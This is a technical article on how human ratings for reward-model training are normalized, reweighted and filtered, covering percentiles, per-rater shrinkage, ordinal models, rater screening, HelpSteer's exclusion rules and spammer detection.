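*ReasonEdit* supports its choice with a single sentence, reporting that it was "slightly superior" to raw averages and z-scores in leave-one-out tests. Such tests typically compare one rater's scores with the combined scores of the others. The paper used both Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, and Spearman correlation, which depends only on their order. It gives no figures, so the size of the advantage is unknown. The probit cannot have contributed to the Spearman result, because it leaves the order unchanged.

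Their other statistics suggest one reason why the advantage might be small. They describe the four remaining raters' agreement on rank order as strong (Kendall's W of 0.69 to 0.80) and agreement on the actual scores as moderate to good (intraclass correlation of 0.56 to 0.69). But these measures use different scales. With four raters, those values of W correspond to an average rank correlation of 0.59 to 0.73 between pairs of raters. If the intraclass correlation also describes individual raters, the two kinds of agreement were nearly equal. The four raters would then have been using the rating scale in much the same way, leaving little for any normalization to correct.

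A leave-one-out correlation also measures only how well raters agree, and in the translation experiment by Kreutzer and colleagues, agreement was a poor predictor of the reward model's quality.

Such conversions may make little difference. In 1932 the psychologist Rensis Likert proposed scoring attitude questionnaires by converting the answers to points on a bell curve. Ferguson's *A Study of the Likert Technique of Attitude Scale Construction* (1941) reports that totals of plain scores from 1 to 5 correlated 0.99 with totals of the converted scores. However, Likert's conversion used the distribution of answers from a whole group of people, not from one rater, and totals over many questions hide differences on individual ones, so the choice could matter more for an average of a few scores per output.

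Research on recommender systems provides stronger evidence for percentiles. Mansoury and colleagues trained two recommendation algorithms on four datasets of film and book ratings, using raw scores, z-scores or percentiles. They measured the quality of each user's top ten recommendations on a scale from 0 to 1. The version closest to midpoint percentiles gave the best results of the three in all eight comparisons. On MovieLens, which has a million ratings, it raised quality from 0.116 to 0.156 for one algorithm and from 0.145 to 0.157 for the other, while z-scores made no difference to either. A third algorithm, which relies on users with similar tastes, performed the same with all three kinds of input.

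These gains may not carry over to reward models. A recommender predicts what one person will like from that person's own past ratings, mostly of films they chose to watch, while a reward model usually predicts a pooled judgment of outputs that someone else selected. *Preference-Based Graphic Models for Collaborative Filtering* (Jin and colleagues, 2003), an earlier recommender study, found that a model that used only the order of people's film preferences did much worse than one that also used their numerical ratings. Percentiles contain no more information than that order and its ties, so the poor result may have come from the particular model rather than from the missing distances between ratings.

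Percentiles have not become standard even for rating image edits. *MIEScore* (2026), a later dataset with more than 108,000 average scores, still uses z-scores.

### From the targets to a trained policy

ReasonEdit trains both a reward model and a policy. The reward model takes the two images, the instruction and a critique, and predicts the critique's three targets. Most of its training loss comes from the size of its prediction errors, so the spacing between targets matters as well as their order. On held-out critiques, its predictions had Spearman correlations of 0.90 to 0.94 with the human scores. These correlations show that the model could learn the four raters' combined judgments, but they don't show whether percentiles made those judgments easier to learn.

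The policy writes critiques of image edits and also gives each edit three scores of its own. The human scores influenced the policy in two ways. First, the researchers used them to select critiques for it to imitate, keeping only those that scored above 0.7 on all three criteria. They added critiques from larger models and had experts review the whole set, which left about 12,000 examples.

Then they used reinforcement learning. For each of 4,000 image edits, the policy wrote four critiques, and the reward model's scores determined the reward:

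reward = 0.3 · logic + 0.4 · accuracy + 0.3 · usefulness

The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each reward with the average for its group of four critiques. It makes critiques above the average more likely and those below it less likely. Adding a constant to all the rewards would therefore have no effect, but stretching the extremes can change which critiques become more likely. Suppose four critiques have percentiles of 0.50, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.98. Their average is 0.695, so GRPO would make the third critique slightly more likely. The probit transform changes the values to 0, 0.25, 0.52 and 2.05, with an average of 0.71, so GRPO would make the third critique less likely.

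The policy learned to write from percentiles, but it learned to score the edits from a second set of human ratings with a different normalization. These ratings come from *LMM4Edit*, in which Xu, Duan and colleagues (2025) had 15 people rate each edited image and converted the ratings to z-scores. The researchers trained the policy's scores on this data during both stages.

After reinforcement learning, the correlation between the policy's scores and the human ratings rose from 0.903 to 0.932. The reward may have had little to do with this improvement, because the reward model evaluated only the written critiques and the researchers were still training the scores directly on human ratings. The critiques also became more similar to the reference critiques, but the researchers did not report having people rate the new ones. They had turned to reinforcement learning partly because the policy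 was too harsh on edits, and they acknowledge that it was sometimes still too strict about good ones afterwards.

They compared versions that differed in the stages of training and in the part of the network that produces the scores. They did not report training a reward model or a policy on raw or z-scored critique ratings, or on data that included the fifth rater's scores.

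## Can each rater's personal scale be estimated instead?

Z-scores and percentiles treat every rater's batch as equally good. A developer who already has a reward model can drop that assumption by comparing each rater's scores with the model's rewards for the same outputs. The simplest way is to assume a straight line:

score = slope · r(x, y) + offset + noise

Each rater has their own slope and offset, and all raters share the reward model r. The noise term covers everything else that affects a rating, from accidental errors to personal taste.

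In the batch example, one rater scored good answers 70, 80 and 90, and the other scored bad answers 10, 20 and 30. If the reward model gives these answers rewards of 7, 8, 9, 1, 2 and 3, both raters have a slope of 10 and an offset of 0, and correcting for their scales preserves the difference in quality. But these estimates depend on the reward model. If it overrated the good answers by 2 each, the first rater would look 20 points too strict.

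### How far to trust one rater's data

The obvious method is to fit a separate line to each rater's scores by least squares. With few scores, the line follows the noise. Two scores, for instance, determine a line that fits them perfectly, however careless they were. For a rater with n scores, the fitted slope has a sampling variance of

noise variance / (n · variance of the rewards for the outputs that the rater scored)

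The slope is therefore unreliable if the rater scored few outputs or if the reward model considers them all about equally good.

The opposite choice is to use one global slope and offset for everyone, which ignores real differences between people. Shrinkage is a compromise. Suppose a rater's true offset differs from the population average by d, and the estimate from the rater's own scores is wrong by e. Across raters, d has variance τ² (the between-rater variance) and e has variance V (the sampling variance). The rater's apparent difference from the average is d + e. If the developer accepts a fraction w of it, the remaining error is w·e − (1 − w)·d. When d and e are independent, the average squared error is

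w²V + (1 − w)²τ²

The first term is the cost of believing noise, and the second is the cost of ignoring a real difference. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives wV = (1 − w)τ², so the best weight is

w = τ² / (τ² + V)

Suppose the between-rater variance is 4 and a rater appears to be 20 points more lenient than average. The weight depends only on the ratio of the variances, so their units don't matter.

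| Sampling variance | Weight w | Leniency credited to the rater | Average squared error, global offset | Average squared error, separate fit | Average squared error, shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 16 points | 4 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 12 | 0.25 | 5 points | 4 | 12 | 3 |

When the sampling variance is 12, fitting the rater separately produces three times as much error as ignoring their personal offset. Shrinkage does better than both in every row.

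In practice the developer has to estimate τ². The fitted offsets vary more than the true ones because they include sampling error, so the usual estimate is the variance of the fitted offsets minus their average sampling variance. If the result is negative, the developer sets it to zero, which gives every rater the global offset. The same steps work for slopes.

The method comes from a surprising 1961 result by James and Stein, which Efron and Morris (1975) recount in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and Its Generalizations*. James and Stein found a way to estimate several averages together that always has a lower expected total squared error than using each sample average.

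### What shrinkage gained on real ratings

Raj (2026) applied shrinkage to reward models in *PEBS* (per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage). Raj trained a reward model on comparisons from PRISM, a public dataset of people's scores for chatbot answers, then estimated a slope and an offset for each of 1,394 people who had given at least six scores. Raj tested how well these estimates predicted other scores from the same people.

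| Method | Root-mean-square error, in points out of 100 | Change from one global scale |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model without a fitted scale | 27.13 | +6.3% |
| One slope and offset for everyone | 25.52 | |
| Separate fit for each person | 23.73 | −7.0% |
| Separate fits with shrinkage | 23.33 | −8.6% |

Personal scales reduced the error by 2.2 points, of which shrinkage accounts for only 0.4. The best predictions were still typically off by 23 points. The test was fairly easy, because scores from one conversation could appear in both the fitting data and the test data. When Raj held out whole conversations, the improvement over the global scale fell from 8.6% to 5.9%. In that stricter test, P-GenRM, an alternative method that sorts people into learned types, achieved an 8.1% improvement.

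On PRISM, correcting only the offset reduced the error by 7.5%, while correcting only the slope reduced it by 0.7%. Raj also shuffled the rewards so that they no longer had anything to do with the outputs, and only the offset correction still reduced the error. Even with meaningless rewards, PEBS can estimate that some people usually give higher scores than others, and this accounted for most of the benefit on PRISM. On PluriHarms, the dataset of harm ratings, correcting either the offset or the slope alone increased the error, while correcting both reduced it by 9.7%.

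PEBS predicted better than the global scale once a person had given about five ratings. With about three ratings it predicted worse, and with none it uses the global scale. Separate fits without shrinkage needed 20 ratings per person to match the global scale. The worse result at three ratings is possible because the PEBS formula guarantees an improvement on average only if its assumptions hold and the variances are known. Raj recommends keeping the global scale until a person has given five ratings.

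Raj also derived a formula that uses the variances and the number of ratings per person to forecast the gain. On four datasets, the forecasts were within 0.2 percentage points of the actual gains. On MultiPref, where people recorded preferences on a five-point scale, the formula forecast a gain of 18.0% but the actual gain was 0.5%. Raj attributes the failure to the model's assumption of bell-shaped variation, which doesn't suit a few ordered categories. Many preference datasets use such categories.

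The worst results came from HelpSteer2, a dataset that doesn't identify its raters. Raj treated its five scoring criteria, such as coherence and verbosity, as if each were a rater. The results depended heavily on which language model the reward model was built on. For reward models trained to predict coherence, PEBS reduced the error by 42% with Phi-3 as the base model but increased it by 171% with Llama-3-8B and by 110% with Yi-1.5-34B. The result for a fourth model was inconclusive.

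The two models that failed gave similar scores to almost everything, which leaves little information for estimating a slope. Raj treats the link between similar scores and failure as a correlation, not a proven cause. These tests involved criteria instead of people, so they are more a warning about poor reward models than evidence about raters. On PRISM and PluriHarms, PEBS improved predictions with all three reward models Raj tried, including one built on a smaller Llama model.

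### Why pair accuracy stays the same

PEBS can't improve a reward model's ability to pick the better of two outputs. Raj proves that if every rater's slope is positive, pair accuracy is the same with personal scales as with a global one, because multiplying both rewards by the same positive slope and adding the same offset doesn't change which is higher. The choice of the best of several answers doesn't change either.

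On PRISM, one of the 1,394 slopes was slightly negative, but measured pair accuracy was still 68.34% with both kinds of scale. PEBS instead improves calibration, or how closely predicted scores match the scores people give. Calibration can affect training because the size of a reward gap influences the policy. Raj reports that the average Bradley–Terry loss on held-out comparisons fell by 5.7%, although the median change was close to zero, so a minority of comparisons produced the gain. Raj links the gain to people with unusual offsets. But offsets cancel when one person compares two outputs, so any direct effect on this loss must have come from the slopes.

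PEBS also leaves the shared reward model unchanged, so it doesn't alter how much each rater influenced that model. (Raj separately used the corrected scores to train policies, which a later section covers.) To change raters' influence, a developer could run the line backward before training:

estimated quality = (score − offset) / slope

The developer would then have to combine the estimates from different raters. If everyone's scores contain the same amount of noise in points, the maximum-likelihood method weights each estimate by the square of the rater's slope. In the invented ratings table, rater 1's scores span 90 points and rater 4's span 8. If those ranges reflected their slopes, rater 1's estimate would count about 127 times as much as rater 4's. If the two raters' noise differed by the same ratio as their slopes, their estimates would count equally. The developer therefore needs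 to know how noisy each rater is, as well as their slope and offset, to decide how much influence each should have.

A developer can instead estimate personal scales while fitting the comparisons. In *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025), Lamparth, Grabb and colleagues had eight mental-health clinicians rate possible answers to 57 ambiguous questions from 0 to 100, for example about whether to admit a patient. The researchers converted the ratings to comparisons and fitted a Bradley–Terry model with two extra numbers for each clinician:

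P(A preferred to B) = σ(offset + slope · (quality of A − quality of B))

This offset shifts the probability toward whichever answer the formula lists first. It doesn't measure leniency, which has already canceled. The slope describes how closely a clinician's choices follow the shared ranking. It also affects the clinician's influence, because an equally surprising choice pulls the quality estimates four times as hard when the slope is 2 as when it is 0.5.

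Lamparth and colleagues limited slopes to that range and added penalties that pulled slopes toward 1 and offsets toward 0. These penalties work much like shrinkage, but the researchers chose how strong to make them instead of deriving their strength from the between-rater variance. After fitting, they discarded the slopes and offsets and kept the quality estimates. By these estimates, the answer that the question's creator considered best was always among the top three of five, whereas the ordinary Bradley–Terry model ranked at least one such answer last. The researchers acknowledge that this isn't an ideal test, partly because they designed the questions to have several defensible answers.

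### Who loses from shrinkage?

PEBS shrinks estimated offsets the most for raters with few ratings. In PRISM, the noise has a standard deviation of about 23.5 points, and the between-rater variance of the offsets is about 116. The formula therefore gives a weight of 0.56 to someone with six ratings and 0.97 to someone with 144, the most in the dataset. If both people are truly 25 points more lenient than average, PEBS will on average estimate that the first is 14 points more lenient and the second 24.

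Pulling each person's estimate toward the average works well across the whole group but poorly for a person whose scale really is unusual. PEBS predicted scores better than the global scale did for 71.9% of people and worse for 28.1% (392 people). Some of the 392 may have done worse by chance, because of which scores Raj held out. Others may have had unusual scales that PEBS pulled too close to the average. Raj warns that if people from underrepresented groups tend to give fewer ratings, their estimates will move toward the average more than other people's, and recommends checking for this when unusual raters matter to a decision.

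The problem predates reward models. In another article, Efron and Morris note that the usual shrinkage estimate has a high expected error for cases far from the average. They propose rules for compromising between the shrunken and separate estimates, which reduce that error and still perform well for typical cases. PEBS doesn't use such a rule.

Correcting by demographic group would not solve the problem. Raj tested whether age, gender, region, education, political orientation or English fluency explained people's slopes and offsets in PRISM. After correction for multiple tests, only the link between gender and offset was significant, and gender explained less than 2% of the variation in offsets. People in the same group evidently use the scale in very different ways. The groups may still want different things from a chatbot, since Raj's test covered only how people use the scale.

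The slope may also reflect more than how a person uses the scale. It measures how much someone's scores rise when the shared reward rises. A person who values short answers will have a low slope if the reward model scores long ones higher, even if they use the whole scale confidently. A person who prefers the answers that the reward model scores low will have a negative slope. Raj attributes most of the variation in PRISM slopes to differences in values, not to noise. Shrinking these slopes toward the average makes the predictions overstate how much dissenting raters agree with the majority.

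### Estimating cut points instead of a line

A straight line also treats all one-point steps on the scale as equal. On a 1-to-5 scale, a rater may give 4s freely but almost never give a 5. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that treating ordered categories as evenly spaced numbers can reverse estimated effects, and that more data won't fix the error.

Ordinal models replace the line with cut points on a hidden scale of quality. A rater gives a 5 if their impression of an output is above the top cut point, a 4 if it is between the top two, and so on. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) uses a common version, the cumulative link model:

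P(score of k or less) = σ(cut point above k − quality)

If an output has a quality of 1, a lenient rater whose top cut point is 0.5 has a 62% chance of giving it a 5, while a strict rater whose top cut point is 2 has a 27% chance. The model can therefore attribute a 5 from the lenient rater and a 4 from the strict one to the same quality.

Researchers use several models of this kind, which differ in how much they let raters vary.

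| Model | What it describes | What can vary between raters |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative link with personal leniency | Chance of a given score or less | One number that shifts all the cut points together |
| Graded response | Chance of a given score or more | How sharply the rater separates good from bad, and each cut point |
| Many-facet Rasch | Odds of a given score against the one just below it | Severity, and in some versions each cut point |

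*Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025) used the cumulative link model to compare people's ratings of answers from language models and human therapists. It assumed that raters' leniency follows a bell curve, which pulls the estimates for people who gave few ratings toward the average. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) applied the graded response model to AI judges, treating each wording of the judging prompt as a rater.

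Personal cut points can describe habits that a slope and an offset miss, such as avoiding the ends of the scale. But they require more data, because a seven-point scale has six cut points per rater, while a slope and an offset are only two numbers. *Inferring ground truth from multi-annotator ordinal data* (2013) warns that with personal cut points, the ratings may no longer be enough to determine the items' true quality on the original scale.

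Raters also need to score some of the same outputs. Otherwise, an ordinal model has the same batch problem as z-scores. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) recommends having three to five people rate each output, with shared outputs connecting all the raters.

They applied a many-facet Rasch model with personal cut points to ratings OpenAI had collected for an early experiment in training models to summarize. Fifteen raters had scored summaries of news articles from 1 to 7 on accuracy, coherence, coverage and overall quality. The summaries came from 19 sources, including language models and people. T5 had the highest raw average of the language models. After the adjustment, two models trained with human feedback ranked above every other model and the human-written summaries. The top-ranked model had received many of its scores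 from strict raters, including one who strongly favored the middle of the scale.

The new ranking is weak evidence, however. Many summaries had only one rater. The researchers also failed to fit a model that included the source, so they fitted a separate model to each source's summaries. Separate models don't automatically share a zero point, so their quality estimates may not be comparable. The researchers also had no independent measure of quality to check whether the new ranking was better. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call the work a proof of concept.

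Adjusting for severity also leaves a lot of disagreement. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, fitted a many-facet Rasch model to ratings of 1,600 summaries by three experts and five crowdworkers. The model estimated a separate severity for each rater but used the same cut points for all of them. Its predictions still had a root-mean-square error of 0.89 points on a 1-to-5 scale.

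The results also still depended on who did the rating. The researchers compared the adjusted human scores with similarly adjusted scores from seven AI judges. The rank correlation was 0.41 for all eight people and 0.69 for the experts alone. Correcting for severity evidently did not make the crowdworkers' scores interchangeable with the experts'.

The cut points can also reveal a badly designed scale. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) had nine language models rate social media comments for signs of hate speech. The models agreed well on whether comments called for violence, yet the fitted cut points for that question were out of order. That can happen when raters rarely use the middle answers as separate steps. Merging adjacent answers may fix this, but rescaling each rater's scores won't.

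Ordinal models can also be part of reward-model training. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes reward models trained on comparisons with seven levels, from "significantly worse" to "significantly better". The researchers learned the cut points together with the rewards. On held-out comparisons, the predicted level was off by 1.06 on average, compared with 1.73 at best when they trained a reward model by other methods and fitted the cut points afterward. PEBS also fits its scales after training, so it may miss some of the benefit of learning both together. But Afsharrad and colleagues used the same cut points for every rater, and one of their two datasets, HelpSteer2, has no rater IDs, which are needed to learn personal cut points.

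## How do dataset builders decide which raters and ratings to drop?

The methods described so far keep a rater's judgments and change how much they count. Dataset builders also drop judgments altogether, in four ways:

- Screening turns people away before they contribute to the dataset.
- Rater exclusion drops everything that one person submitted.
- Rating exclusion drops single judgments and keeps the rest of that person's work.
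- Item exclusion drops an output, or a whole prompt, because raters disagreed about it.

All four need some way to recognize a bad judgment. Preferences have no answer key, so builders usually check whether a rater's answers agree with their own or with those of other raters. A rater can fail this check by being careless or by having different preferences.

### Screening at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's early projects compared raters with the researchers. For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), the labeling company Scale AI mixed benchmark questions into the ordinary work and tracked how well each rater answered them. The team threw away data from raters who did poorly. It had first asked for scores from 1 to 10, but found raters' performance hard to gauge that way. Even on the simpler task of picking the best of several summaries,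 an author and a rater made the same choice only 38% of the time.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained and screened new raters in a paid trial. The raters compared pairs of summaries, and for some pairs they immediately learned which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The team kept raters who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough, and later fired the lowest performers.

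On one set of summaries, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. The difference is within the margin of error, but agreement with a researcher was a loose standard, because a rater who disagreed with one researcher might have agreed with another.

Stiennon and colleagues also excluded low-confidence ratings when they selected their best reward model. Raters recorded how confident they were in each choice, and the researchers estimated the confidence level above which each rater would agree with them 80% of the time. They counted only choices above that level, so raters who often disagreed with them had to be more confident for their choices to count. Filtering the training data in similar ways generally made the reward model less accurate.

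For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues used four criteria:

- agreement with the researchers about which texts were sensitive, for example because they were toxic or political
- agreement with the researchers' rankings of outputs
- the quality of the candidate's own answers to sensitive prompts, which the researchers scored from 1 to 7
- the topics and cultural groups for which candidates felt able to recognize sensitive speech

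The researchers aimed for at least 75% agreement and an average score of 6 for the written answers, but treated these as soft cutoffs and made the final choice subjectively. They used the last criterion to give the team a broad range of knowledge, because the company could not legally hire by demographic group.

The screened raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, compared with 77.3% for a separate group hired from the same vendors without the screening test.

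In the invented ratings table, which raters pass depends on the researchers' own answers. Suppose the researchers rank the outputs A, B, C. Raters 1 and 4 agree with them on all three pairs, rater 2 on two and rater 3 on one, so a 75% cutoff admits only raters 1 and 4, the two who put A first. If the researchers rank them B, A, C instead, only rater 2 passes. A real test would use many more comparisons, but it would still favor people who share the researchers' tastes.

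According to Chalkidis, Anthropic selected its most prolific crowdworkers in 2022 and did not filter them by agreement or other direct measures of quality, partly because it hoped to get more diverse data.

### How HelpSteer2 excluded half its ratings

Nvidia's HelpSteer2 dataset combines the other three practices. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, had about 1,000 people in the United States score answers from 0 to 4 for helpfulness and four other qualities. They filtered the ratings as follows:

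- Three people rated each answer. If their helpfulness scores differed by more than 2 points, two more people rated it.
- The researchers kept only the three ratings that agreed most.
- The vendor, Scale AI, removed ratings from people it considered "untrusted" or who consistently disagreed with others.
- The researchers dropped a prompt if the remaining helpfulness scores for either of its two answers differed by more than 2 points.

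Dropping disputed prompts removed about 10% of the samples. In total, the researchers and the vendor excluded about half of all ratings. An average of 3.41 people rated each sample, so keeping three ratings per sample and then dropping 10% of samples would exclude only about a fifth of the ratings. More than half of the exclusions therefore probably came from the vendor's checks on raters and their work.

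Keeping only the three ratings closest to each other can change a score a lot. Suppose five people rate an answer 1, 1, 4, 4 and 5 on a 1-to-5 scale. Keeping 4, 4 and 5 raises the mean from 3.0 to 4.33. The original ratings covered the whole scale, but the remaining ones differ by at most one point, so the answer now looks uncontroversial. The two people who gave it a 1 may have been careless, or they may have noticed an error that the others missed.

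The result can also depend on a single rating. If one of the 4s had been a 2, the rule would have kept 1, 1 and 2. The mean of all five ratings would have fallen from 3.0 to 2.6, but the mean of the retained ratings would have fallen from 4.33 to 1.33.

Recruiting extra raters also helps keep disputed answers in the dataset. On a five-point scale, the closest three of five scores always fall within 2 points of each other. An answer with five usable helpfulness scores would therefore always pass the final check if the researchers chose the closest three by helpfulness. The prompts they dropped presumably had fewer usable ratings, or the researchers also considered other qualities when choosing which ratings to keep. Either way, the final score can look reliable even when the five raters were deeply split.

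### Why agreement rises after filtering

Wang and colleagues measured agreement with a version of Cohen's kappa that penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For helpfulness, kappa rose from 0.465 in the first ratings to 0.706 after the team clarified its guidelines, removed some raters' work and kept only the closest ratings. Dropping disputed prompts raised it to 0.791.

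Clearer guidelines may well have improved the ratings, but selecting for agreement raises kappa even if the ratings are no better. If five people answer a yes-or-no question by tossing coins, at least three answers will always match, so keeping the three that agree most turns random answers into perfect agreement. The last step in HelpSteer2 shows a similar effect. It checked only helpfulness scores, and agreement on verbosity rose only from 0.536 to 0.548.

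The researchers acknowledge that people may disagree because a question is subjective, not because they misunderstood the task. They chose the 2-point limit as a compromise between keeping data and removing noise.

### HelpSteer3 applies the rule to comparisons

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng et al., 2025) continued this approach with more than 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions. It also screened specialists more strictly, requiring relevant degrees for science and mathematics, work experience for programming, and fluency for languages other than English.

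Three to five people compared each pair of answers on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). The scale had no zero, so raters could not record a tie. The researchers again kept the three closest judgments and dropped the pair if these differed by more than 2 points. For the remaining pairs, they averaged the three judgments and rounded to the nearest whole number.

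Raters could also mark both answers as invalid, and one such vote was enough to drop the pair for everyone. If a rater strongly preferred the less popular answer, their own judgment could be removed.

Under these rules, the three retained raters prefer the same answer in every pair used to train the reward model. Retained judgments can differ by at most 2 points, so they can favor opposite answers only if they are −1 and 1. Three judgments that include both values average either −0.33 or 0.33, which rounds to 0, and the researchers excluded pairs with a score of 0 from the training data.

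Suppose five people rate a pair of answers −3, −3, 1, 2 and 2. The average is −0.2, slightly in favor of the first answer. The rule keeps only 1, 2 and 2 and records a 2, which means the second answer is "better". This matches the majority's preference but leaves out the two people who thought the second answer was much worse. The pair gets the same label as it would if all five people had rated it 2.

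The final dataset had a kappa of 0.89. The researchers credit this partly to their hiring and quality checks and partly to removing outlying judgments and disputed pairs.

### Exclusion on the ratings table

Exclusion can also reverse the effect of normalization. In the ratings table, rater 3 ranks the outputs B, C, A and has the lowest average rank correlation with the other raters, at −0.17. The averages are 0.33 for raters 1 and 4 and 0.50 for rater 2. A builder who drops the least typical rater would therefore drop rater 3. Other exclusion rules give different results:

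| Treatment | Output A | Output B | Output C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z-scores, all raters | 0.33 | 0.55 | −0.88 | B |
| Z-scores without rater 3 | 0.85 | 0.32 | −1.17 | A |
| Mean of the three closest raw scores | 56.7 | 62.0 | 52.3 | B |
| Z-scores after dropping output C | 0 | 0 | | Tie |

Converting the scores to z-scores had moved B ahead of A. Without rater 3, A wins whether the builder uses z-scores, raw means or percentiles, so which raters the builder keeps now matters more here than which of those three treatments the builder uses.

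A second round of exclusion would drop rater 2, who agreed most with the others at first but agrees least once rater 3 is gone. That would leave raters 1 and 4, who rank the outputs identically. The data would then show perfect agreement that A is best, although two of the original four raters preferred B.

Keeping the three closest raw scores, as HelpSteer2 does, instead drops rater 1's score for every output, even though rater 1 ranks the outputs exactly as rater 4 does. Rater 1 uses the ends of the scale, and the rule treats that habit the same as a difference of opinion. Normalizing the scores first could change which ones the rule drops.

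Item exclusion might remove C, because its scores range from 0 to 62. Without C, A and B tie, as they did in the section on z-scores. We can't tell from any of these results which rater was right.

### What developers disclose

The table summarizes what little Chalkidis found about these choices in large AI companies' public documentation up to 2025.

| Developer and model | How it selected raters | What it excluded |
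|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, InstructGPT | Screening test | Duplicate prompts, prompts with personal information, very long prompts and ties |
| OpenAI, GPT-4 and later | No information | No information |
| Anthropic, 2022 research | Most prolific workers | Ties and the weakest preferences |
| Meta, Llama 2 | Tests of writing and understanding of guidelines, perhaps only for people who wrote example answers | Manual review, apparently only of example answers |
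| Meta, Llama 3 | No information | Pairs with similar answers |
| Google, Gemini 1 | Considered demographic diversity for some data, with no details of screening | No information |
| Google, Gemma | No information | No information |
| Alibaba, Qwen | No information | No information |

None of these entries gives the share of human preference judgments that a company dropped because raters disagreed. For Claude 3 and 4, Anthropic described in general terms how outside platforms hire and manage the people who choose between outputs.

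More recent documents add little. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure under the EU's AI Act, mentions that the company and its vendors "create data" and that experienced professionals contributed examples of real-world work. It does not disclose who judged outputs, how the company screened them or what it excluded. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 devotes less than a page to crowd workers.

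Google (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* both list "human-preference data" among the types of data used to train Gemini after the initial stage. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, part of an index that scores AI companies on openness, gave Google 0 for disclosing how it acquires data.

Dataset papers usually give more detail, but their figures need careful reading. Jin, Yuan and colleagues (2025) report in *Omni-Reward* that they discarded 23% of samples and then another 15%. The total is 38% if both figures are shares of the original samples, but about 35% if the 15% is a share of the remaining samples. Only the second step removed samples because of disagreement; the first removed samples with invalid judging criteria. The figures also describe a benchmark for testing reward models, which three doctoral students labeled, not the researchers' training data.

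### When models decide what to keep

AI models can also do some of the filtering. According to *Gemini 2.5*, a set of online notes about Google's model, Google uses the model itself to help with quality control, including for reward-model data. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) explains in detail how such a system can work. The team collected 40 million preference pairs from public datasets and kept 26 million.

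In the first stage, people checked a small set of pairs, using search engines and AI tools when needed but making the final decision themselves. These pairs served mainly to test the reward model and to guide the language models that labeled its training data. When the reward model got a checked pair wrong, the system found similar unchecked pairs and had language models judge them, with human-checked examples in the prompt.

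The second stage used no human judgments of individual pairs. If the best reward model from the first stage agreed with a pair's existing label, the system kept the pair. Otherwise, language models decided. A further check used another reward model, trained only on human-checked pairs. The check kept a label if this model agreed with it and either the language models or the best first-stage reward model did too.

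A pair was kept if the first-stage reward model gave its label a probability above 50%. This threshold was low, because in a Bradley–Terry model it only requires the preferred answer to have a higher reward, by any margin. New reward models therefore learned partly from pairs that an earlier one already ranked the same way as the label.

Liu and colleagues also trained an experimental version on discarded pairs with their labels reversed. Reversing a label has a stronger effect than excluding it, because the choice then counts for the answer that the person rejected. Suppose 70 of 100 people prefer one answer, which gives a Bradley–Terry reward gap of ln(70/30), or 0.85. Dropping 15 of the 30 dissenting choices raises the gap to 1.54, and reversing those 15 instead raises it to 1.73.

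Reversing a label makes sense if the label marks a wrong answer to a math problem as the better one, but on a matter of taste, reversing it would record the opposite of what someone wanted. The researchers reduced this risk in the second stage by using only pairs that people had not originally labeled. Pairs with human labels went into the first stage, where people or language models could still overrule the original choice.

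## Who is removed when outliers are removed?

To see whom a filter removes, researchers need a dataset that still contains the careless raters, along with separate evidence of who they are, but few dataset builders keep both. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) considered 22 datasets for *Balancing Quality and Variation* and could use only two. They call careless raters spammers, a loose term for people who answer without reading or trying.

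| | DICES-350 | Mechanical Turk survey |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Judge whether 350 chatbot conversations are safe | Answer 16 questions about online piecework |
| Scale | Safe, unsure or unsafe | 7 points |
| Raters | 123 | 207 |
| Known spammers | 19 | 40 |

Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) built the dataset described in *DICES Dataset* to study how people from different backgrounds judge safety. For *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP*, Huang, Fleisig and Klein (2023) surveyed workers on MTurk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, about pay, privacy and rejected work. The survey asked for opinions, so a good filter would keep every honest answer, however unusual.

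Fleisig and colleagues scored each rater's reliability in three ways:

- Cohen's kappa, the measure of agreement used for HelpSteer2, compares two raters at a time. The researchers averaged it over all of a rater's possible partners.
- CrowdTruth compares each rater's answers with everyone else's and penalizes disagreement less on items that divide people.
- MACE, which the next section explains, estimates how often each rater reports the label that it infers to be true.

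They then removed more and more of the lowest-scoring raters, and checked how many of those removed were known spammers and how far the average answers moved from those of the honest raters.

On the survey, no method at any cutoff classified raters more accurately than leaving everyone in. Removing people improves accuracy only if more than half of those removed are spammers, so at every cutoff at least half of the people removed were honest. On DICES, kappa and MACE were more accurate than leaving everyone in, but they worked best when they removed only 2% to 4% of raters, or about three to five people. CrowdTruth soon became less accurate than leaving everyone in as it removed more raters.

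With every method, removing more people eventually pushed the average answers away from those of the honest raters. Fleisig and colleagues recommend removing fewer than 5%, which is about six people in DICES and ten in the survey. That limit leaves most of the spammers in the data, since DICES has 19 and the survey has 40.

### Why agreement protects people who always click the same answer

Most of the spammers gave answers that looked like everyone else's. Those who stood out, mainly in DICES, gave nearly the same answer every time, which made their answers less random than those of honest raters. Filters based on agreement can miss these spammers and remove careful raters.

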